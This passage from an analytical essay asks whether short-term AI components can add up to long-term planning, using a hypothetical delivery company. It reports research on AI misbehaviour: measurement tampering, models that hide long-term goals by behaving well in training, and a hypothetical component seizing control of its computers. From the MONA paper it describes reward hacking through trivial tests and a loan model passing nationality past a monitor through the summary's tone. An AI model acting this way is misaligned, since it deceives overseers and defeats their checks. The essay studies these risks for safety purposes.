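In most of the arguments so far, the components' own goals don't change. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman in 2022 that short-term training could change those goals too. He agreed that AI would probably have its main advantage in short, well-defined work, and that deliberately relying on such work could significantly delay serious alignment problems. But he thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one way powerful AIs might come to have long-term goals, which is that developers train them on purpose to be long-term planners. He described two others.

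One argument begins with how developers judge an AI's work. They can read the work and the AI's reasons for it, which Christiano calls process-based feedback, or they can try the work out and measure the results. Measuring results is often more informative, especially when the AI knows more than the person checking it. But it also rewards an AI for interfering with the measurements, for instance by writing software that hides complaints from users.

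Suppose the delivery company judges its letter-writing component by how many landlords accept an offer within a week. The component learns to promise repairs that the company has no budget for. When the landlords complain eight months later, the company marks those letters as failures and retrains the component on them. The component might learn to stop making false promises, or it might learn to make only those that nobody will discover within eight months. In the second case, the company has taught a short-term component to plan eight months ahead. If the company repeats the process with problems that take longer to surface, the component may learn to plan even further ahead.

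Christiano notes that this could happen even if developers never retrain on the late discoveries. For example, 95 per cent of candidate systems might have short-term goals and tamper whenever that serves those goals, while the other 5 per cent have long-term goals and hold back. Developers who reject every system they catch tampering will keep the 5 per cent.

He made a "wild" guess of a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem, soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the techniques of 2022. The chance of AIs with long-term goals would be lower, because that would also require developers to respond to the tampering in the wrong way.

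Edelman doubted that they would. For the problem to grow so large, AIs would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, or companies would have to ignore the failures they discovered. He compared using a misaligned AI to hiring a dishonest employee or keeping sloppy accounts. Companies take expensive steps to avoid both because they bear much of the harm themselves, whereas nearly all the harm from carbon emissions falls on other people.

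Another commenter thought society would suffer the worst harm, because companies would use whatever training made the visible problem go away. Christiano expected tampering to do companies some harm, but said they could often fix any problem common enough to affect profits with a little more training. This seems to me the weak point in Edelman's reply. A company that loses money because of false promises to landlords has a strong reason to fix the problem, and retraining on the old letters may be the cheapest way to do it.

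Barak suggested dividing the work further, with one AI writing code, another looking for bugs, and human managers judging each change by a simple measure, such as how quickly a website loads. Christiano liked the idea and was fairly optimistic that it could work beyond human level, but he wasn't sure how far. He compared the managers to non-technical people settling arguments between senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good today.

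Since then, developers have increasingly used process-based feedback, which rewards individual steps, partly because rewarding only results works badly on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives an agent little information about which of its actions helped. Rewarding steps could reduce the incentive to tamper, but some of the new methods score a step by how promising it looks for the whole task. A component trained this way gets quick feedback but still learns to make choices for the sake of later results.

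*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds evidence for the first half of Christiano's argument, though the second half remains speculative. It reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that only works on the tests. It also predicts that many such AIs will not care about being caught later, at least until developers train them to care.

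The post also describes a danger that applies especially to combined systems. If one copy of an AI adopts an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, it might pass that goal to other copies through shared memory. Redwood Research considers this speculative too, but the delivery company's shared record would make it easy for such a goal to spread.

Christiano's other route, which needs no tampering, starts with an AI that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. If the AI understands that developers would change its goal after bad results, it has a reason to perform well. AIs with all sorts of long-term goals would therefore behave well in training, and so would an AI that only wanted to succeed at each task. Developers couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour, and further training on behaviour wouldn't favour the short-term goal. Christiano called the idea speculative but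 plausible, and guessed that there was a 25 per cent chance of it becoming a serious problem, soon enough to matter, that simple fixes couldn't solve.

Edelman agreed that it was plausible, but gave reasons for doubt. An AI with a distant goal has to work out, within each task, that doing the task well will serve that goal. An AI with a suitable short-term goal can learn directly from many tasks what works, which should give it better results. If developers can find the part of a system that represents its goal, they might also be able to discourage long-term goals directly. Most importantly, he repeated the essay's point that the failure would have to happen "all the time", because otherwise people could use the systems in which it hadn't happened.

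Christiano agreed that occasional failures were more likely and much less dangerous. But people might not know which systems had failed, and might prefer those systems. If AIs with short-term goals kept tampering with their measurements, the AIs that seemed to work properly could be those with long-term goals.

More recent work hasn't settled which kind of goal training favours. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes AIs that want reward, AIs that want some distant outcome, and AIs with a collection of narrower motives, and argues that any of them could perform as well as possible in training. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours the long-term goals. But an AI that wants reward can skip reasoning about why reward will help it later, and training may favour faster thinking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*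 makes a similar argument for reward-seeking, close to Edelman's. I don't see how to turn these considerations into a probability, and I read Christiano's 25 per cent as a sign that he took the problem seriously.

If either route is real, the delivery company may be wrong to assume that none of its components is a long-term planner. The strategy could come from one component that looks short-term because of its job and the way the company tests it. In that case, the company might find the cause by studying that component, but could miss it by studying the connections between components.

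### Turning a long-term aim into short-term tasks

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, questioned whether short-term AI would help people as much as Barak and Edelman expect. Barak expected AI tools to supply the memory and speed that people lack. Kosoy replied that he was treating a human with short-term AI as a scaled-up human. She doubted that any short-term AI with easily specified goals would make a human equivalent to that.

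Kosoy's first example was a cyberwar against an AI with long-term goals. Each step might be a short-term task, but people would still have to define "hacking" or "preventing hacking" well enough for their tools to do it. Barak answered that hacking is fairly well defined, because experts catalogue and score security flaws and anyone can check whether an attack works. Kosoy accepted that hacking was an especially bad example for her, but thought her objection still held. Fully describing how a large program should behave could take enormous effort, and an attacker might exploit a hardware fault that the description left out. The problem is worse outside software, where there is no obvious way to verify that a defence against biological attack is foolproof.

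Barak said that defenders didn't need perfect verification, because both sides would have AI tools and neither would necessarily gain an advantage. This is a reasonable point about cyberwar, but Kosoy's argument was about specifying goals and also applies to ordinary strategy. Suppose the director wants to expand only into towns where people will still be glad to have the company in ten years. Her components need a goal for this week. She could tell them to reduce complaints, but they might do so by avoiding difficult customers. Rewarding them for repeat business would encourage low prices that the company can't sustain.

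Her strategy could then fail even if every component does exactly what she asked and has no goal of its own. The company would follow the measures, and over ten years it might go in a direction nobody wanted. She could ask an AI to translate her aim into weekly tasks, but it would need to understand both the aim and the business very well. It would also make many of the strategic choices, much like Ngo's overseer.

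Kosoy's objection is strongest where the important results come late and are hard to measure. For many jobs, an imperfect weekly measure is good enough, and people can change it when they see that it isn't working. The director has had two years of results, so she could have corrected a bad measure if she had been looking for one.

### People as the components

Some recent versions of this view also put people in the short-term roles. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a network of agents that sets the objectives, coordinates everything itself, and hires people for narrow expert tasks or physical work. In such a network, the delivery company's director would be another component, with the bounded task of signing a plan each Monday.

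The paper doesn't treat this as inevitable. It describes a mature economy of AI agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify the work, which is close to what Drexler hopes for. It predicts that businesses will build networks of specialized agents because cheap specialists are good enough for most jobs. A network might become generally capable quite suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. This might also happen without a central orchestrator if agents could find and buy one another's skills.

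*From AGI to ASI* describes a similar scenario on a larger scale, in which collectives are far more capable than their members. Those members are already generally intelligent agents, so we can infer less from the scenario about what short-term components could do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* starts from weaker agents, so it is more relevant to the delivery company.

Such a network may form without anyone noticing, so the paper suggests watching for groups of agents that, across many fields, routinely solve problems no single member could. This monitoring would show what a network can do, but not who chose its objectives. A company whose director sets the objectives and uses good AI tools could show the same abilities as one whose director only signs off on what the AI proposes.

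## The view that the two options are not the only ones

Both sides so far accept the dilemma's second premise, that either people or AI parts select the long-term course of action. But people and AI could share the selecting so thoroughly that neither has done it alone. A company as a whole might also reach decisions that none of its members, human or AI, would have reached. Or its direction could result from competition and from everyone adapting to everyone else, without anything having selected it.

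### Goals in one place and planning in another

In *Decomposing Agency* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author list four things that an effective agent needs: goals, an understanding of its situation, the capacity to plan and the means to act. Separate systems can supply these, as long as something passes information between the systems. People tend to assume that a single AI agent will have all four, as a human being does.

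In the essay's planning-advisor case, a person keeps the goals, the understanding and the means to act, and gets only the planning from outside. She describes her situation and what she wants, and the advisor returns a plan. Like a mathematical function, the advisor gives different plans for different goals, so it needn't want anything itself. People can also plan for goals they don't have, for instance when they work out how a burglar would get into their house.

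An adviser's plan is harder to check when the adviser also supplies the client's understanding of her situation, as management consultants often do. A client who has described the situation herself may notice that a plan depends on a mistake about it. If the delivery company's director knows the towns only through the system's forecasts, she has no independent description to compare with the plan.

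The philosopher Christian List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly carry it out, authorise it or design the system. The client in the planning-advisor case adopts the plan and acts on it, so she is responsible for it even though she could not have written it. The advisor's developers are responsible for how they built it. In the delivery company, the director authorises each plan, but whoever wrote the scoring formula supplied much of the goal, perhaps without thinking about towns.

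Some readers of *Decomposing Agency* doubted that the four parts separate neatly. A capable agent makes plans to improve its own understanding, and what it needs to understand depends on its goals. One reader expected parts that had developed together to work better than parts from different sources, and cited bureaucracies as evidence. *Decomposing Agency* acknowledges that developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goals.

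A defender of the dilemma can reply that even when agency is divided among many systems, something still ranks the options, so we can ask whether a person or an AI controls the ranking. This is a good reply when one part does nearly all the selecting, but often several parts narrow the options in turn.

Suppose the delivery company could follow any of a thousand plans next week. The proposing component drafts five, the evaluator picks one, and the director accepts or refuses it. We can measure each contribution in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. The proposing component contributes about 7.6 bits by narrowing a thousand plans to five, the evaluator contributes about 2.3 by narrowing five to one, and the director's yes or no adds at most one. By this measure, the proposing component does most of the selecting, even though it doesn't rank the plans.

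The measure doesn't account for how important each choice is. The thousand plans might differ only in van routes, while the director's one-bit choice determines whether the company enters a new town. So the defender has to find the part whose choices affect the company's direction, which may not be the evaluator. If several parts affect it, there may be no single answer to which one made the strategy.

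### A group with its own verdicts

List argues that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. He defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as goal-directed, and political scientists do the same with states. If our best explanations require group agents, List says, we have a provisional reason to think they exist. But a group can act together without being an agent, as when workers go on strike and each still decides individually.

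List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. The delivery company would then run on both. Whether it counted as an agent would depend on how its parts fit together, not on how many were human.

A group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three modules at the delivery company vote on whether demand will rise, whether costs will fall and whether to expand. All three accept that the company should expand only if demand will rise and costs will fall.

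| | Demand will rise | Costs will fall | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module is consistent, but the majority verdicts are not, because they accept both conditions for expanding and reject expanding itself. To be consistent, the group must overrule a majority, either by expanding when two modules vote against it or by rejecting a forecast that two modules accept.

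Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* describes the two obvious procedures. A group can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, or it can vote directly on the conclusion. The delivery company expands under the first procedure but not the second, even though the opinions are the same. A direct vote can also accept a conclusion that a vote on the premises would reject. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the original trial involved either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. A majority rejects each ground, yet two of the three judges favour a retrial because each accepts a different ground.

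With more conditions, a group can even adopt a verdict that every member rejects. Suppose expansion also requires that the company can hire enough drivers, and each module votes against a different one of the three conditions. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes on each condition separately will choose to expand, although all three modules would vote against expansion itself.

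The same problem can arise when components produce probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes, as AI components often do. Suppose one module gives rising demand a 90 per cent chance and falling costs a 10 per cent chance, and another gives the reverse. If the two events are independent, each module's forecasts imply a 9 per cent chance of both. If the company averages the forecasts first, it gets 50 per cent for each event and 25 per cent for both. Under a rule to expand whenever the chance of both is above 20 per cent, the company would expand into a town that neither module's forecasts would have justified alone.

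No better voting rule can remove the difficulty entirely. List and Pettit proved an impossibility result about rules that turn members' judgements on connected questions into a group judgement. Such a rule can't do all of the following:

- work for every combination of consistent individual judgements;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for all questions;
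- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group that wants to stay consistent usually gives up the third condition, for example by deciding whether to expand based on its answers about demand and costs. Its view on expansion then depends on its members' views about demand and costs, so we can't learn it by asking them whether they want to expand.

The proof supports Drexler's point that rational parts need not form a rational whole, but it also shows how a group could become consistent, though its decisions could then depart from its members' views. In the delivery company, this would take only a few lines of code that make the orchestrator count votes on the premises. The programmer who wrote them would have affected every later decision to expand, perhaps without considering any particular town.

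Critics doubt that consistency is enough to make a group an agent. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts the theory with an account from evolutionary anthropology of how individuals come to share intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. Other critics point out that members can vote strategically. If Module 2 wanted to stop the expansion, it could pretend to doubt that demand would rise. The modules would then vote two to one against the claim that demand would rise, and the company wouldn't expand. To explain that result, we would need to know what Module 2 wanted, because the group's beliefs wouldn't explain it. A component has no reason to do this if its developers judge it only on the accuracy of its forecasts, but it might if they reward it for the final decision.

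Even so, the theory helps with cases where no individual seems responsible enough. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company responsible as well as its members, and he thinks some AI systems could one day bear responsibility in a similar way. He wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or if someone else has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, calls the demand for moral AI too onerous and points to other ways of checking an AI's quality.

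The defender can reply to the point about group agency that the combined system includes any people who work in it, so if the company as a whole chose the strategy, the combined system is the planner. This is correct, but the original premise was a choice between people and AI parts, and a group made of both is neither. If we reword the premise to include such groups, the second option also covers the ferry company, which had no AI, so "the combined system is the planner" no longer means that AI took over the planning.

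The two options can also both be true. Suppose the director takes Module 1's place and the company votes on the premises. The company expands because she votes that demand is rising, and it wouldn't if she changed her mind. Her judgement changes the strategy, so she is a real decision-maker. But the decision to expand still belongs to the group, because most of its members oppose expanding.

### A direction that nobody selected

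The delivery company could also have expanded without anything selecting a long-term course. Suppose the evaluator's weekly score is the profit in pounds plus five points for each new customer. Each customer sends one parcel a week, which earns £1 at the low price or £3 at the high price, and existing customers never leave. Early on, the low price attracts 100 new customers a week and the high price attracts 10. Once most households have signed up, the low price attracts only 20 a week and the high price 2.

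| Customers at the start of the week | Score at the low price | Score at the high price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 + 500 = 700 | 330 + 50 = 380 |
| 800 | 820 + 100 = 920 | 2,406 + 10 = 2,416 |

The evaluator therefore favours low prices in a new town and high prices in one where the company already has most of the trade. Once the company has most of a town's trade, it can earn many more points for new customers only by expanding elsewhere, and the next town is the cheapest to reach. A one-week score has produced this whole pattern, including the low prices that look patient.

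Competition can make such a pattern look even more deliberate. If ten companies started with different scoring formulas, the only ones left after several years might be those whose formulas happened to produce steady expansion. The survivors would all look far-sighted to anyone who studied them.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the wanderer catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. But the walkers presumably agreed on a restaurant first, so the example shows only that a group can keep its direction despite changes among its members.

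Critch's "Production Web" stories come closer to describing a system that moves in a consistent direction without a planner. Companies adopt AI tools that make management decisions, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need people and begin to use up resources that people need to survive. The stories vary in whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether the companies abandon the banks or the banks automate themselves. The outcome is the same each time because competition removes slower ways of producing things, regardless of who uses them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles and the structure of the market explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. Critch avoids calling the processes agents because he thinks the term would confuse more than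 it would help.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human work, and that this dependence would weaken as AI replaced the workers. The larger system could then move away from what people want even if no AI plotted against anyone and each did exactly what its users asked.

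Attempts to correct the drift in one area can cause it in another. If AI took most jobs, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would relieve the immediate poverty, but it would also make citizens depend more on a government that relied less on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. Nobody has to intend this result, because each step is a sensible response to the one before.

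They also give a small, real example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Nobody seems to have intended Sydney to spread, but this is only weak evidence that an economy could drift out of human control.

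*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. Alignment researchers who replied to Critch couldn't see how the Production Web would go so far if each company's AI really served its owners. A loyal AI chief executive could compete hard and still pay out the profits, or warn the board about where the industry was heading. This objection makes the more extreme stories less convincing, but it doesn't affect the delivery company example, where the evaluator applies the formula exactly as the programmer wrote it.

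The defender replies that drift isn't strategy, because nothing selected it for its distant effects. By that standard, the company's expansion is a by-product of the scoring.

The reply is sound, but it makes the dilemma much less useful. Since the record fits both strategy and drift, the director can't assume that somebody or something planned the expansion. She may not be able to tell them apart by persistence either. If she blocked one town and the company moved into the next, a planner might have adjusted its plan, or the next town might have been the formula's second-cheapest option. She would need the tests for agency described in the next section. Drift can also do as much harm as a bad strategy, so she has reason to look for it even if the dilemma doesn't cover it.

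### Two ends of a scale

The two options do not cover every case. A person can make real decisions within a group that is itself the planner, and a pattern can persist for a long time with no planner at all. We could keep the two options by counting every mixed case as a combined system and refusing to call unplanned drift a strategy, but a board would then learn very little about what to inspect.

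When something does select a long-term course, the distinction works better as a scale. It runs from cases where a person's different judgement would change the company's overall direction to cases where it would change nothing that matters for long. One reader of *Decomposing Agency* made a similar point about AI agents. He expected them always to be less unified than people, so he thought the real question was "how much and in what proportion". A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* likewise thought that "agent" covers a wide range of traits rather than one unified concept.

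The director's place on the scale depends on which decisions her judgement can change. Suppose she refuses to enter Ashby, and the system then proposes Barton. She has changed which town the company enters next, but it is still expanding in the same way. If she limits the company to two new towns a year, she controls the pace. She gets close to the human end only if she can tell the company to stop expanding and improve its service in the towns it already has, and the plans she receives afterwards follow that instruction.

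## How short-term parts can add up to long-term planning

A combined system can plan years ahead even if every component that makes choices considers only the coming week. A system can also plan less far ahead than one of its members, as when a company has a director who thinks ten years ahead but nobody acts on her ideas. To work out how far ahead its company plans, a board therefore has to ask which later consequences affect the company's choices, and how. It can't work this out by finding the person or component that looks furthest ahead.

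### The one-step rule

Let s be the company's *state* on a Monday, meaning everything about its position that affects what can happen next, such as its customers, depots and prices. If the company takes action a, it earns an immediate reward r(s,a) and reaches a new state s' by the following Monday. The one-step rule is to choose the action that maximises

r(s,a) + γV(s')

V(s') is the value of the new state, which is the total reward the company can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each week of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If the company doesn't know which state will follow, it averages V over the possible states.

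Suppose a rival has just opened in one of the delivery company's towns. If the company holds its prices, it earns £5,000 this week and nothing later, because the rival takes the trade. If it cuts prices, it loses £2,000 this week but reaches a state worth £10,000. A component that considers only immediate profit compares £5,000 with −£2,000 and holds prices. If an evaluator supplies the value of the next state, V, and the component discounts it by γ = 0.9, cutting prices is worth −£2,000 + 0.9 × £10,000 = £7,000. That is more than £5,000, so the component cuts prices.

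The component that picks the action does equally simple work in both cases, and all the foresight comes from V. If V is exactly right for every state, following this rule each week gives the company the best long-term result it can get.

The evaluator doesn't have to be a long-term planner either, because it can also work one week at a time. Suppose the state worth 10 is a town with loyal customers that brings in a profit of 1 every week forever. Its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The evaluator can approach this value without calculating the sum. It stores one number for loyal towns and, each week, replaces it with that week's profit from such a town plus 0.9 times the old number. Starting from zero, the number goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and gradually approaches 10.

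After fourteen weeks the stored number is about 7.7, and the rule still narrowly favours holding prices. After fifteen weeks it is about 7.9, and the rule favours cutting prices. The company now gives up £7,000 this week for profits that will arrive over several months. Nobody has changed the objective, and no component has done anything except add one week's profit to a stored number.

Whether this counts as long-term planning depends on γ. If γ is 0.9, a pound that arrives in two years is worth less than a hundredth of a penny today, so the rule plans over months at most. If γ is 0.99, the same pound is worth about 35 pence. Whoever sets γ therefore decides how far ahead the company plans, perhaps without thinking of it as a strategic decision.

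### How far a wrong evaluator can mislead

Real evaluators only estimate V. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε (epsilon). When the rule compares two actions, the estimate may be ε too high for one resulting state and ε too low for the other, so after discounting, the rule can choose an action worth up to 2γε less than the best one. It could make a similar mistake every week, so the company loses at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1−γ) compared with the best strategy. This is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

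*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the Singh–Yee bound, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for choices that also take risk into account. The next state may be uncertain as well. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the bound to cases where the model of what happens next is also inaccurate, which adds terms that are likewise divided by 1−γ. In the delivery company, the forecasting component's mistakes could therefore build up in much the same way as the evaluator's.

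The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses can be far smaller. The economics survey works through a problem about when to replace an engine, with γ = 0.9 and an error of about 4. The bound allows a loss of about 72, and the actual loss is about 2.3, or 3 per cent of that. But the best strategy is worth only about 4.3 from the same starting point, so the one-step rule with a poor V loses more than half of what was available. Evaluating the new strategy and applying the rule again leads to the best strategy in two steps.

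These results give some support to Barak and Edelman's view that superior analysis matters less as the horizon grows. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the worst case eleven times as sensitive to errors in V, and probably makes V harder to estimate. But a human director who relies on the same estimates faces the same problem. An evaluator also only needs to rank the options correctly, so overrating every state by the same amount doesn't change the company's choices.

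### Memory, feedback and selection

A good V is of little use if the company can't tell what state it is in. Suppose it takes four weeks of low prices to win a town, after which the company should raise them. Without the shared record, the pricing component can't distinguish the first week from the fifth. It could keep prices always low or always high, but it couldn't raise them after four weeks.

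Deleting the record might not remove this memory, because the number of customers in the town would still indicate roughly how long prices had been low. An auditor would also have to withhold that number, which the component may need to do its weekly job.

Feedback from results keeps V up to date. Without it, the evaluator's stored number for loyal towns would have stayed at zero, and the company would never have started cutting prices. Suppose instead that feedback is removed once the number has reached 10, and rivals then begin to match every price cut, so that towns won this way earn nothing. The company would keep cutting prices, and each cut would leave it £7,000 worse off than holding them. With weekly updates, the number would fall to 9, 8.1 and then 7.29, and the cuts would stop after three weeks. A system without feedback can still plan far ahead, but it won't correct plans that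 have stopped working.

Selection among components can produce foresight even when no component estimates V. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners meant to consider only immediate results. In one test, a learner repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward in the next round, so a short-sighted learner should not have cooperated.

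Simple learning methods generally behaved as intended, although Q-learning, a common one, sometimes failed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often produced learners that acted to improve later results. The reward for each step hadn't changed, but the selection process compared learners after many steps, so it favoured those whose earlier actions had improved their later results.

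The delivery company could do this by accident. Suppose it runs ten versions of its pricing component in ten similar towns and trains each one on weekly profit. Every quarter it replaces the two worst versions with copies of the two best, based on profit in the quarter's final week. A version that happens to cut prices early will have more customers by then, so the company will tend to keep it. After a few rounds most versions may cut prices early, although none was trained on profit over more than a week. The manager who set up the comparison probably intended it as quality control. Christiano worries about a similar effect when developers retrain a system on failures that surface late, though in that case the developers do the selecting.

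Krueger and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. The company could do the same by moving each version to a different town every week. Moving the learners worked in simple tests but not in a simulation of a news recommendation service, where selection made users' interests shift earlier and faster. The learners were far simpler than current AI systems, so the study shows how selection can lengthen a horizon but gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

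### Rewards for predicted results

In the online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Edelman considered a component that is rewarded immediately, based on a prediction of long-term results. He called it a possible middle ground between short-term and long-term AI, but felt it was closer to a long-term agent. The delivery company would have such a component if it scored each Monday's proposals by forecast profits over five years. The component would have a bounded task and be scored the same day, but it would choose plans for their expected effects years later.

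Edelman seems right about how such a component chooses, but unlike an ordinary long-term agent, it gains nothing from what actually happens in five years. The commenter he was answering described a planning component whose only goal was to make a certain number in its computer's memory small before its current task ended. It would normally write good long-term plans, because this was the best way to get a small number, and it would have no reason to plan a takeover in advance. But if it gathered enough resources and power by ordinary means, it might one day find that it could seize control of its computers and change the number directly.

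Edelman asked why a component that predicts accurately wouldn't include the takeover in its earlier plans. The commenter replied that a small number in some future task would be worth nothing to the component now. If this is right, a component can write a twenty-year plan even though its own goal extends only to the end of that afternoon. An auditor who read the plan would find no sign of the danger.

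A more ordinary risk is that the component learns to exploit errors in the forecast. Suppose five plans are all actually worth 7, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The top-scoring plan will be overrated unless all five forecasts are too low, which has a 1 in 32 chance. This does no harm here because the plans are equally good. But a component that develops its plans by trial and error could find much worse ones that the forecast happens to rate highly.

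### When an overseer supplies the foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a version of this middle case at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, which is when an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an AI one step at a time. At each step, the AI maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's score for how useful that step is likely to be in future. This score replaces γV(s') in the one-step rule. "Approval" here means the overseer's prediction of future usefulness, not formal consent to a proposal.

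The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which also rewards early steps for what happens later. Both methods received the same feedback. In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted its input. Across the problems, MONA scored lower on the measured reward but better on separate, high-quality tests.

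The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's finances in 70 per cent of cases and their nationality in every case. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Ordinary training produced a model that beat this limit while almost never triggering the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through how positive the summary sounded. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model's score was roughly the best possible without using nationality.

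This second result is also relevant to Drexler's proposal to control what information passes between components. The model passed forbidden information through the summary, even though the summary was the only connection between the two steps and a monitor read all of it.

The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the task. With a one-step horizon and accurate scores from the overseer, the agent did this. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

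Looking further ahead can earn less. Farquhar and colleagues built a small problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91, the best possible result, while looking two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA's protection depends on where the overseer's score comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based the score on the decision that a separate, unchanging AI model made after reading the summary. The model in training learned to influence that decision through the summary's tone, and the reward hacking returned. The researchers therefore recommend that the overseer judge how useful a step looks without seeing its consequences, so that results don't feed back into the component's training.

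A drawback of the method is that a component won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move that expert players at first took for a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it. But the AI can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the score correctly measures how well the overseer would do after each step, the AI will do at least as well as the overseer would alone. If the score correctly measures how well an ideal player would do, the AI finds the best possible strategy.

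If the delivery company used MONA with the director's own predictions as the score, the strategy would largely be hers even if she wrote no plans, because the components would learn to propose what she expected to work. If she thought the company should stay in its present towns, they would learn to propose that. But if an AI evaluator gave the scores, the foresight would come from the evaluator. So the same formula can describe a company directed by a person or by its AI components.

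A director who gave the scores could still lose control. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA leaves an AI with an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. MONA also can't stop reward hacks that need only one step. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they think people can usually detect and fix.

The three main experiments also trained one AI at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether separately trained components might learn to cooperate. The researchers did run a series of auctions with two AI bidders, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders experimented with this and signalled through the size of their opening bids, but never settled into it. The researchers thought the training setup probably caused this, so the result doesn't show that separate components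 won't collude.

### Testing whether the company plans ahead

The delivery company's record could reflect either a long-term strategy or unplanned drift, so the director needs to know what the company would do in different circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

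For the delivery company, the useful experiment is to change the later effects of price cuts while keeping this week's effects the same. Suppose new customers now leave after a month. The drifting evaluator from the previous section counts only this week's profit and new customers, so it still scores low prices higher in a new town, and the company keeps cutting them. An evaluator that estimates V would score price cuts lower once it had learned about the change. If the state after a price cut were now worth 2 instead of 10, cutting would score −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 against 5 for holding, and the company would hold its prices.

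The drifting company would adapt if price cuts stopped attracting customers this week, so it also counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but with a horizon of a week. It could measure its horizon by changing the effects of its actions at different delays, such as a week, a quarter and two years, and finding the longest delay at which a change still altered its choices.

A similar experiment can separate goals from the means to them. It tests whether the company would still respond to changes in how well price cuts attract customers if customer numbers no longer affected profit. If it would, the system treats new customers as a goal in themselves, as the drifting evaluator does. If it would not, the system pursued customers only for the profit they would bring.

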